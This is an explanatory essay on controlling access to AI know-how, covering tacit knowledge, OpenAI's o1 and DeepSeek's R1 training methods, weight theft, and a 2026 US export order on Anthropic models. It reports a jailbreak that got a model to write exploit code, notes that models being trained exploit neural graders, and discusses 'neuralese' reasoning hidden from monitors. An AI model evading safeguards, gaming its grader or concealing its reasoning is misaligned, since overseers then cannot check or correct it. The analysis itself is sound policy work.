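# Governing access to the technical know-how behind artificial general intelligence

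## What is technical know-how in AI, and who holds it?

Technical know-how in artificial intelligence (AI) is the knowledge and skill needed to build an AI system. Some of it is in published papers, some in private code and documents, and some only in the heads and habits of engineers. Much of the interest in controlling it comes from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that would match or exceed people across most intellectual work. Whoever can obtain the know-how for AGI, or keep it from others, may influence who builds such a system, when they build it, and how it is designed. Governing access to know-how means deciding who may learn to build AI systems, rather than who may use existing ones.

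### What goes into a frontier model

Frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, are built from three main inputs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, lists these as compute (the calculations that chips perform), data (the material the model trains on) and algorithms (the methods that turn the two into a working system). Developers begin by choosing an architecture, the mathematical layout of the network. They then pretrain the network on an enormous body of writing. It repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to improve the predictions. In post-training, developers show the model examples of the behaviour they want, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and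 training reinforces whatever earns a reward. Anyone who has the resulting file of weights and enough hardware can run the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, pretrained its V3 model, which has 671 billion weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

Building a model takes know-how at every stage. The designers of DeepSeek's V3 saved calculation by choosing an architecture that routes each token through a small part of the network, using only 37 billion of its weights. Developers also have to decide which web pages to keep, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that such filtering can materially change how well the model performs. They then have to choose a size, a schedule and dozens of settings for the training recipe. Running large clusters of chips takes engineering skill too. DeepSeek's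 engineers sort the model's responses by length and pack them into equal chunks so that the chips waste little time on padding, and they move idle models out of the chips' memory between phases.

Knowledge of what failed can save months, but it is easy to overlook. Guo and colleagues compared their reinforcement-learning algorithm with an older standard one, PPO, on a mathematics test. PPO did considerably worse at the default setting in most public code, but nearly caught up after they changed that setting from 0.95 to 1.0. A team without that experience might well have dropped PPO and never learned why it did worse.

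Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call much of this know-how algorithmic insights, which they define as "the novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. They include ideas, their practical implementation, and any other know-how that would meaningfully speed up an outsider who obtained it. By that definition, a record of failed experiments also qualifies. They exclude chips, raw datasets, model weights, and general knowledge that is already public. Know-how is a broader term that also covers public knowledge and the ability to put knowledge to use. That ability matters because, as they point out, a stolen recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out.

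### The forms that know-how takes

Published science, such as papers, textbooks and released code, is the most familiar form of technical know-how. The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, became public this way.

Unpublished documents and code hold the specifics, such as the exact mix of training data and the logs of failed experiments. Several companies may hold the same secret at once. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck gives the example of the Chinchilla result. This was the finding that developers with a fixed amount of computing power had often made their models too large and trained them on too little text. He says people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, knew this before Google's DeepMind laboratory published it.

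A rival can also benefit just from knowing that something works, without any instructions for doing it. There are many possible research directions and chips are expensive, so news that one direction has succeeded makes trying it much less risky.

The remaining kind is tacit knowledge, skill that people cannot fully write down and that they pass on mainly by working together. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea. He argued that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to state the rule for doing so. The sociologist Harry Collins later looked for tacit knowledge in laboratories.

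### The laser that nobody could build from the literature

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which he disguised as "Origin", had one working early in 1968, after experts had told its builders the principle could not work. The laboratory kept the device classified for two years. Most British physicists first learned of it from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, and a fuller article followed in June. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven and later at five laboratories in North America.

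The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. This was partly because researchers wrote the early articles mainly to claim priority. A member of Origin told him that what you publish is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for others to do it too. Laboratories succeeded after personal contact through visits and telephone calls, often several rounds of them. Four of the twelve transfers Collins traced involved people moving for longer periods, for example on fellowships or student placements.

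Secrecy explains only part of this, because the builders did not fully understand their own laser. One of them gave Collins four conflicting theories of how it worked. A source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossible, but another succeeded completely with electrodes filed roughly from templates, as did an American laboratory with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

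It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. Collins conceded that a new, experimental field was probably an unusually favorable case for his thesis, and that someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything. Computer code, unlike banister rails, can also be copied exactly. But Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, again found personal contact important, this time among physicists who spent years trying to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire crystals. In a 2010 book, which Taber reviewed, he argued that a significant kind of tacit knowledge belongs to the group rather than to any single member. If that holds for AI laboratories, a company that hires away one engineer may not gain the knowledge that the engineer's group holds.

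### Reasoning models, from o1 to R1

OpenAI's release of an early version of o1 in September 2024 shows that a company can disclose one form of know-how while withholding another. o1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working in a readable chain of thought before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement, described the general method but not the details needed to reproduce it. It disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model's chain of thought by large-scale reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. It also reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, with one attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

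In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the algorithm or say exactly what it rewarded or which questions it trained the model on. It showed a few sample chains of thought and hid the rest, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison found it frustrating that developers had to pay for reasoning text they could not see. Buck estimates that OpenAI had by then kept the advance secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when an internal project called Q* already existed.

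Outsiders therefore had to infer the reward, the algorithm and the data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer, unlike a training trick that leaves no trace in the product.

DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and Guo and colleagues describe the method in detail. Its core is short enough to state here. Take a question with a checkable answer and sample a group of responses from the model; DeepSeek used 16. Score each response by fixed rules: whether the final answer is right (or the code passes its tests), and whether the response follows the required format. Then compute an "advantage" for each response:

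advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how much each step can change the model. Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are right, and count only the reward for correctness, 1 or 0. Each right response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. DeepSeek applied this procedure directly to the pretrained V3, without showing it how to reason, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, gave responses that were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages, with thousands of cleaned-up examples at the start, about 800,000 later on, and two rounds of reinforcement learning.

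Guo and colleagues also report what went wrong, and they disclose much more than the first TEA laser articles did. They avoided using neural networks to grade reasoning tasks because the model being trained learns to exploit them. Random sampling that worked well in one stage produced incoherent text in a later one.

| Part of the method | OpenAI's o1 (2024) | DeepSeek's R1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
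| That reinforcement learning on chains of thought works | Announced, with scores | Confirmed, with scores |
| Learning algorithm | Not named | Equations and settings published |
| What earns a reward | Not described | Rules published |
| Training questions | Not described | Types and numbers published |
| Chains of thought | Hidden, apart from samples | Open to anyone who runs the model |
| Weights | Kept private | Released |

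DeepSeek still left some things out of what it published. It reported using 26,000 mathematics questions and training V3 on plain web pages and e-books, but did not say exactly which ones. Buck observes that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, still keep their data mixes secret, though he doubts that this matters much. The list of contributions credits three people with overseeing the final phase of training and monitoring how it behaved. What they had learned to watch for is probably the closest equivalent here to the laser builders' skill, and it is hard to see how a paper could convey it.

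The sequence of dates does not establish how much DeepSeek took from o1. Members of its team had already described the core algorithm in a 2024 paper, and they present the decision to skip human demonstrations as their own hypothesis. They also disclose that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on some ability indirectly, but they say they did not add such text on purpose. DeepSeek's method works, but OpenAI's announcement does not give enough detail to tell whether OpenAI used the same one. Every competitor did get proof from o1 that this general direction was worth pursuing.

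### Who decides on access

Individual researchers have always had some say in what know-how they share. The physicists Collins studied tried to seem open by answering visitors' questions, but volunteered nothing; one said that he told the truth but not the whole truth. Researchers at AI companies still have some of this discretion. Buck writes that those he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, while others occasionally reveal what seem to be important secrets.

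Employers now make most of the important decisions about sharing know-how. OpenAI chose to hide o1's reasoning, and DeepSeek chose to publish R1's method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assume the same arrangement, leaving each developer to determine which of its insights are sensitive. Companies also restrict know-how internally. Buck estimates that becoming a technical employee closes more than half, but not all, of the information gap between a well-connected outsider like himself and the chief executive. His median guess is that a job inside a frontier company would currently teach him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is one person's guess, though he says that company staff he asked gave similar answers. It concerns information useful for making AI safe, so someone trying to build a rival model might put the figure higher.

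Governments can classify research in their own laboratories, as Canada did with the laser, and restrict the export of technology. They can also force companies to disclose information. According to Buck, California's law SB 53 requires companies to report to the state every three months on the risks of models they use internally. A company can file these reports without revealing how it trained the models.

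## How does governing know-how differ from controlling a finished system?

A finished system is a trained model that someone can run, whereas know-how is the knowledge needed to make one. Most people use a model by sending requests to the developer's servers, and they see only its answers. Others have a copy of the weights and run the model on their own hardware. A company can close a user's account, but it cannot retrieve weights that someone has copied. The table compares both kinds of access with know-how.

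| | Use through the developer's servers | A copy of the weights | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the controller restricts | Requests to one model, and its answers | One very large file | Methods, code, records of experiments, what people remember |
| When control can act | After training, for as long as the developer hosts the model | After training, until someone copies the file | Before training, and before anyone has designed the model |
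| Size | Only text and other answers leave the building | Hundreds of gigabytes, or terabytes | From one sentence to a large body of code |
| Can anyone reverse a release? | Yes, by closing accounts or switching the model off | No | No |
| Signs of a breach | Logs of requests and answers | A long, heavy transfer of data | Often none |
| Who bears the restriction | Customers | Staff who handle the file, and outsiders who would have run it | Researchers, and outsiders who would have learned from them |
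| What a thief gains | Answers, until someone notices | One working model | The ability to make successors, given chips, data and engineers |

### One model, or the means to make more

The bottom row matters most to anyone concerned with who builds AGI. A thief who copies a frontier model's weights can run and adapt the model at once, without doing any research, but it becomes outdated as its original developer trains the next one. A thief who takes a method has no model to run, but can use the method in every model they train from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned the core of this technique before its inventors published it could have made any language model it trained much more usable, including each later generation. They conclude that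 certain insights are, in some respects, worth more strategically than any single model.

That conclusion depends on who the thief is. A group that can't carry out a training recipe would do better to steal the weights, though it could still sell the recipe. A method also loses value once others discover it themselves, which may take weeks or years. A stolen method is therefore probably worth most to a well-funded laboratory slightly behind the leader, which is also among the most likely to discover the method on its own.

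Weights are easier to guard than methods because a company can decide where they are stored. An earlier RAND report on protecting weights set out five levels of security, and by the second level a company keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops. This rule removes whole categories of attack. No similar rule works for methods, because researchers need them to do their jobs, and one training recipe may sit in code, documents and memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that completely isolating insights is extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. They instead recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information and staff so that few people know the whole.

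The burden then falls on researchers. At the highest of the five levels for insights, a company would ban remote work on them and restrict its researchers' travel, and it might house staff on site. Most outsiders would notice nothing, though some might miss the chance to learn something from a conference talk.

### Twenty-three days or a hundredth of a second

Suppose that a company caps all traffic leaving its datacentre at 1 megabyte (a million bytes) a second, and that it has a model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each. To copy the weights out, a thief needs:

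2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

The thief would have to use the entire allowance for more than three weeks, leaving no room for the company's own traffic, and someone ought to notice. A written description of a training method might take up 10 kilobytes, or roughly 1,700 words:

10,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 0.01 seconds

Lowering the cap on outgoing traffic does little to protect the description. At 1 kilobyte a second, sending out the weights would take about 63 years, while sending out the description would take 10 seconds. To delay the description by a day, the company would have to limit its outgoing traffic to about one character every nine seconds.

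The cap protects weights less than the 23-day figure suggests. A thief who compressed the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, would need fewer than 12 days. A model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take less than eight days to steal at one byte per weight. The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

Not all know-how is compact. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention training pipelines that run to tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines would still pass the cap in two seconds, but nobody could memorise them or explain them in conversation, so size gives some protection against spoken leaks. However, larger pieces of know-how do not seem to be more important. The attention mechanism at the heart of the transformer was one of the most valuable insights in the field, and it is simple enough to leak through an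 overheard phone call. These calculations don't apply to tacit knowledge, like that of Collins's laser builders, because nobody can send it as a file.

Leaks of know-how are also hard to detect. If a rival's next model is better, the company that was ahead cannot easily tell whether the rival stole a method, guessed it from the product or found it independently. This doubt applies to DeepSeek's R1, which was released after OpenAI's o1.

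### Test it, watch it, refuse it, withdraw it

A developer that hosts its own model can still control it in several ways after release. For example, on 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two sets of rules. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it restricted Mythos 5 because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

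Outsiders could test the system before its release. The US government, the British government's AI Security Institute and several private organisations joined Anthropic's staff in spending thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). After the release, Anthropic could refuse individual requests using classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block the model from answering requests that look dangerous. It deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a trick that got slightly past the boundary would still not reach the worst material. It could also monitor use, and it required customers' data to be kept for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. It could also deny users access entirely, as it did to almost everyone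 with Mythos 5.

The controls used on a finished system don't work on an idea. A laboratory can test a new training method on a small model, but how dangerous the method is depends on what somebody later builds with it. Once a rival has learned the method, the laboratory can't log the rival's use of it or filter that use with a classifier. The laboratory can stop sharing the method, but it can't remove the knowledge from people who have already learned it.

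Anyone who holds the weights escapes most of these powers too. The classifiers and logs run on the developer's servers, and someone with their own copy of the model can leave them out. Even on the developer's servers, the safeguards are imperfect. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model that resists every "jailbreak", a technique for getting past the safeguards. A reported jailbreak led the US government to use the most drastic of these powers, withdrawal.

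### The licence order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. Bloomberg saw a copy, and Business Standard carried its report as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick required the company to apply for a licence before any export or transfer "of the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. In US export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

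Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The other company was Amazon. According to Anthropic, the model was Fable 5, and Amazon's researchers had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

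How much this mattered is disputed. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and reported that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, and the administration had a different complaint, that the company had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

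The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. It said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people.

On 26 June, in a second letter, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, approved users could have Mythos 5, while nobody else could have Fable 5, which had more safeguards. This makes more sense if the government cared mainly about who had the model, since it had chosen the approved organisations.

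Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, which by its own figures blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence for either model. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that he did so after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including looking for security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The settlement covered only these two models, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out, and the government could take similar action against a future model from any laboratory.

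### What the order reached, and what the staff still knew

In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to people typing questions into a finished product. These controls already covered know-how. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that "technology" under the statute includes information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Source code and unpublished technical data have also long come under the same rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*.

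Lawyers disagreed about whether export controls could cover remote access to an AI model. Mayer Brown describes it as new to control the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, and to treat remote access to it as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues that because Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or source code, it is hard to say what technology Anthropic has released to them. By contrast, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Members of Congress wrote on 18 June to ask for the legal basis, and a customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

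For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use Mythos 5, and for 18 days they needed one to use Fable 5. They presumably could not handle the weights either, since the Harvard Law Review essay notes that access to weights probably counts as a release of technology. But the essay also reads the letter as aimed at the models, and Lutnick did not order Anthropic to keep these employees away from its training methods or experiment records. A foreign researcher who had worked on Fable 5 could no longer use it without a licence, yet would still have known how the team had filtered the data, which settings mattered and what had failed.

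No order could have taken that knowledge away. But a government can forbid people to pass on what they know, or keep them from learning more. One source told KEYT, a Californian television station, that the administration's early discussions of an executive order on AI had included a ban on foreign nationals working on such models. Officials left the ban out of the order the president issued on 2 June. It would have limited who could acquire know-how, whereas Lutnick's letter ten days later limited who could use the product.

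The order had gaps even as a control on use. *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, says nothing in the order prevented an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer abroad. The order could still make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to hunt for vulnerabilities with Fable 5, which seems to have been its purpose, but it could do very little to prevent a foreign laboratory from building an equally capable model.

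### Acting before the system exists

Anthropic had declined to pause, and it had finished and released the model by the time the government intervened. Any control on a finished system has the same weakness, because someone has already built the system and the controller can act only against models it can name. That may be soon enough if the worry is a hostile foreign user, but a licence for foreign customers comes too late if the worry is the builder or what an AGI might do inside the laboratory that trained it.

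Control of know-how can take effect earlier than control of a finished system, and it can affect systems that nobody has designed yet. Suppose everyone who understood how to train reasoning models had kept the method secret. Officials would not have needed a list of models to restrict. Any team that wanted a reasoning model, including teams formed after the secrecy began, would have had to find the method itself or do without.

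The same reach makes the control imprecise. Anthropic's classifier could block a request for an exploit and let through most requests for help with ordinary code, whereas withholding the training method would have denied users both kinds of help. Whoever controls the know-how also has no system to test and must decide by guessing what future developers will do with the idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it highly contested whether such general insights should be spread or restricted, and take no side. It is also hard to tell whether the secrecy is working, because a rival that has the method may not reveal it, and one that lacks it may be about to discover it.

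### Where the two run together

The distinction is useful but imperfect, because a copy of the weights reveals some of the methods behind them. An engineer can read the architecture from the files of an open-weight model, including the number and size of the layers and how the model routes each token. The files do not contain a list of the training data or any record of failed experiments. A company that loses its model therefore loses part of the know-how too, even if it guards its documents carefully. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give this overlap as one reason to build protection for insights on top of protection for weights.

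Know-how can also be powerful for people who could never train a frontier model. Some insights concern what to do after pretraining, such as how to fine-tune or prompt a model. These often take few resources to apply, so a small team could take an open-weight model that someone else trained and use such a method to make it considerably more capable.

Answers can also teach a rival through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The Harvard Law Review essay expects the Commerce Department to rely on this in defending its order, arguing that if enough answers let a foreign laboratory reproduce the model's abilities, giving access is much like handing over the technology. Anthropic would find this hard to deny because it has often warned that DeepSeek and others extract capabilities from its models in this way. The essay responds that a company selling a compiled program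 has not legally released the source code, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from the program to the code. That may settle what "release" means in the regulations, but not how much a rival can learn from answers. The more it can learn, the more a restriction on use also restricts know-how.

A model's output can itself be know-how. Just Security argues that a frontier model's outputs can occasionally count as export-controlled technology, for example when an employee tests whether an unreleased model can help with chemical or biological weapons. The same would apply to a model that could explain how to build its successor. Companies in other industries log who has opened which controlled file. For AI laboratories, Just Security recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because the controlled information may not exist until someone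 asks for it.

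## How could access to know-how change which AGI gets built?

Controlling access to know-how affects development before anyone has designed the system, so it can change what people build as well as who may use it. It might alter which organisations can build AGI, and how many. It might also determine whether safety techniques are ready when the capabilities they must handle arrive. A design that becomes public early may attract so much further work that a better one never catches up. A developer may also pursue a risky technique only because it expects to keep that technique to itself. These effects all assume that developers lack know-how rather than chips.

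### Who can build AGI, and how many

Organisations with similar methods make different choices. DeepSeek, for example, released the weights of its reasoning model, and OpenAI did not. The first AGI would probably have different safeguards and serve different people depending on which of them built it. Withholding a method just long enough to change who builds AGI first could therefore matter a good deal, even if it barely changed when AGI arrived.

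The number of builders also matters, because competition affects how carefully each one works. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on rivalry between states, cites a long line of research in which competition leads to more risk-taking, especially when other people bear some of the harm. Each competitor expects that if it waits, a rival will deploy first and take the benefits. A laboratory can spend six months testing a model and still be first if its lead is two years, but not if it is two months. Know-how that reaches the follower shortens the lead, which leaves the leader less time to work on safety without being overtaken.

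More builders also means more chances for somebody to misjudge a danger. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on steering technology towards safety, explains this with the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose that one organisation acting alone is enough to cause the harm, and that all of them mean well but sometimes make mistakes. To put illustrative numbers on it, let a training method be too dangerous to use, and give each organisation that has it a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If n organisations decide independently:

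chance that at least one goes ahead = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each organisation independently had a 5% chance of making a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 5% with one organisation, 23% with five and 92% with fifty. Real laboratories hire from one another and read the same papers, so their mistakes are probably correlated and the true figure would rise more slowly as organisations are added.

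If only one organisation can build AGI, the design depends on that organisation's judgement, and no equally informed outsider can point out its mistakes. The organisation could also train the system to favour its owner, and the rest of the world would have trouble finding out. Spreading know-how reduces these dangers but makes a race more likely, so the best number of builders depends on whether these dangers are greater than the danger of a race.

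### Safety techniques before the capabilities they must handle

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. His 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* restated the idea with more emphasis on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. He doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but he thought people had more influence over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order.

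Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into advice for governments and research funders. They name three kinds of technology worth advancing early, and Sandberg gives examples of each:

- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. In the 1960s, the American military began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks against unauthorised use.
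- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the thing that causes it, as a universal vaccine would do for a whole class of viruses.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

For AI, a safety technology might be a training method that makes models reliably honest. Software that finds and repairs vulnerabilities before an AI attacker can use them would be a defensive technology. A narrow system that does one job well could sometimes substitute for a general one.

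Sandbrink and colleagues set two conditions for differential technology development. Someone has to be able to anticipate or identify what a technology will do, and someone has to be able to change its timing relative to other technologies. They find that both are "sometimes viable", and their claims for the idea have become more modest over time. An early version of *Differential technology development* (2022) presented it as a principle of responsible innovation, and held that it can still be useful when a harmful technology has already spread widely. By December 2023 they were calling it "one lens" for generating options, which people should then weigh more broadly. They renamed the paper *Risk-sensitive innovation* for the peer-reviewed version (2024).

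The condition on relative timing is easy to neglect. What matters is the period during which a capability exists and the technique for handling it does not:

exposure = date the safety technique is ready − date the capability arrives

Suppose a capability will arrive in two years and the safety technique it needs in five, leaving three years of exposure. If keeping a training method secret delays the capability by 18 months, the exposure falls to 18 months. But safety researchers outside the leading companies may need the same method to do their work. If the secret delays them by 18 months as well, the exposure is still three years, and the only gain is that it starts later. Buck estimates that a company job provides 2.5 months of foresight, which suggests that the delay to outside researchers is real but may be small.

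Slowing a technology takes different powers from speeding one up. Sandberg reviews many attempted bans and finds that they tend to work when the technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority decides. They tend to fail when many parties are involved, have strong reasons to want the technology, and can develop it cheaply and out of sight. A training method is very valuable and easy to hide, but training a frontier model with it takes a large datacentre, which is hard to hide. A government may therefore find it easier to slow the use of know-how than its spread.

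Speeding up a protective technology needs less agreement. A single funder who sees its value can start the work even if every other funder wrongly turns it down, so the unilateralist's curse works in society's favour. Sandberg expects this approach to work best when the technology acts directly on the problem, people can agree on whether it worked, and it improves on an existing technical core. Solar panels met these conditions, and their price has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of total shipments. AI safety research meets them less well, since people disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe. Sandberg still thinks this research is the most plausible way to avoid the risks of powerful AI, because such AI is too desirable for restrictions to hold.

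Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. He points out that people are better off with locks on their doors, even though locks won't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition has stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop, without a ban. By the same reasoning, secrecy could still be useful despite leaks if it delays rivals long enough.

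### Designs that are hard to displace

Several designs might lead to AGI, and developers may not settle on the best or the safest one. One reason is the "hardware lottery" (Hooker, 2020), in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each weight in a network. But training a network consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and the ordinary processors of the time had to pass all their data through a single narrow channel to memory, so networks with many layers were impractical. The favoured programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited a rival approach in which people wrote out knowledge as logical rules. She suggests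 that this approach stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted the tools.

Graphics chips, which were designed for video games and animation, ended the wait. They do many simple calculations at once, which is what a neural network needs. In 2012 a Google experiment used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

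Newer chips are more specialised, which Hooker thinks makes it harder to try something unusual. She cites researchers who tried to train capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to track how the parts of an object fit together. These ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on chips built for standard networks. When she was writing, a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers prefer designs they expect to last. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that because chipmakers now optimise for transformers, researchers may neglect other kinds of language model, such as text diffusion, which refines noise into text over many steps.

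Hooker writes about chips and programming tools and says little about secrecy, but access to know-how probably contributes to the same process, because people can only build tools for a design they know about. Once a company publishes a method, outside engineers write software for it, students learn it and chipmakers plan for it. A company that hides a better method gets none of this help. Sandberg lists further advantages of arriving first, including a head start in investment and influence over public attitudes, technical standards and regulation.

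Publishing could therefore favour a safer design. Two designs for a reasoning system might perform about equally well, with one much easier for people to inspect. If the inventors of the inspectable design publish it two years before anyone finds the other, the opaque design has to compete with mature software and chips made for the inspectable one. If they keep it secret, the opaque design may get the head start. Secrecy can also influence which design a rival chooses. In 1940, American physicists kept a measurement on graphite secret, which may have helped push German scientists towards a different reactor design.

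Lock-in has limits, though. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available and so creating a market for them. Neural networks eventually displaced the rule-based approach, even though the available tools had favoured it for decades. Hooker also admits that it is hard to establish whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her history is evidence that a poor fit with existing tools can delay a good design by decades, but not that it can exclude one for ever. A delay that long could still determine how people build the first AGI.

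### Neuralese and the value of keeping a technique secret

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, proposed slowing AI research to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Its AI 2040 plan would let the public see nearly all frontier research immediately. One of the group's arguments for this openness concerns "neuralese", which is reasoning a model does in a form people cannot read.

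A model could reason by passing lists of numbers from one step to the next, instead of writing out its reasoning in words as o1 and R1 do. These lists could carry much more information than a few words, which might make the model more capable. But someone checking whether the model was planning to cheat on a test would have no reasoning to read. Many AI researchers think readable reasoning helps with safety and would be sorry to lose it, though it isn't a perfect guide to what a model is doing.

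According to the AI 2040 plan, companies have a reason to work on neuralese anyway. The first company to get it working gains an advantage over its rivals, and any company that holds back may fall behind. Each might prefer that everyone keep to readable reasoning, but none can be sure the others will. If all research were public, rivals could copy any success at once, so a company would give up readable reasoning for an advantage it couldn't keep. It could also see that nobody else was seriously attempting neuralese, and stop worrying about being overtaken.

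Some invented numbers show how this depends on time. Suppose neuralese would bring a company an extra $40 million in profit for every month that no rival has it. The research costs $100 million, and losing readable reasoning adds $60 million in testing and repairs.

| Hypothetical figures, in millions of dollars | Exclusive for 12 months | Exclusive for 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit, at 40 a month | 480 | 40 |
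| Cost of the research | −100 | −100 |
| Cost to the company of losing readable reasoning | −60 | −60 |
| Net gain or loss | +320 | −120 |

With these figures, the company breaks even after four months (160 ÷ 40 = 4), so it has a reason to go ahead if it expects to keep the secret for longer than that. Fear of rivals adds to the pressure. If the company would lose $20 million for every month that a rival alone had the technique, a rival getting there first would cost it $240 million if the secret lasted a year and $20 million if it lasted a month. None of these sums includes harm to anyone outside the company, so the project might be profitable and still be a bad idea.

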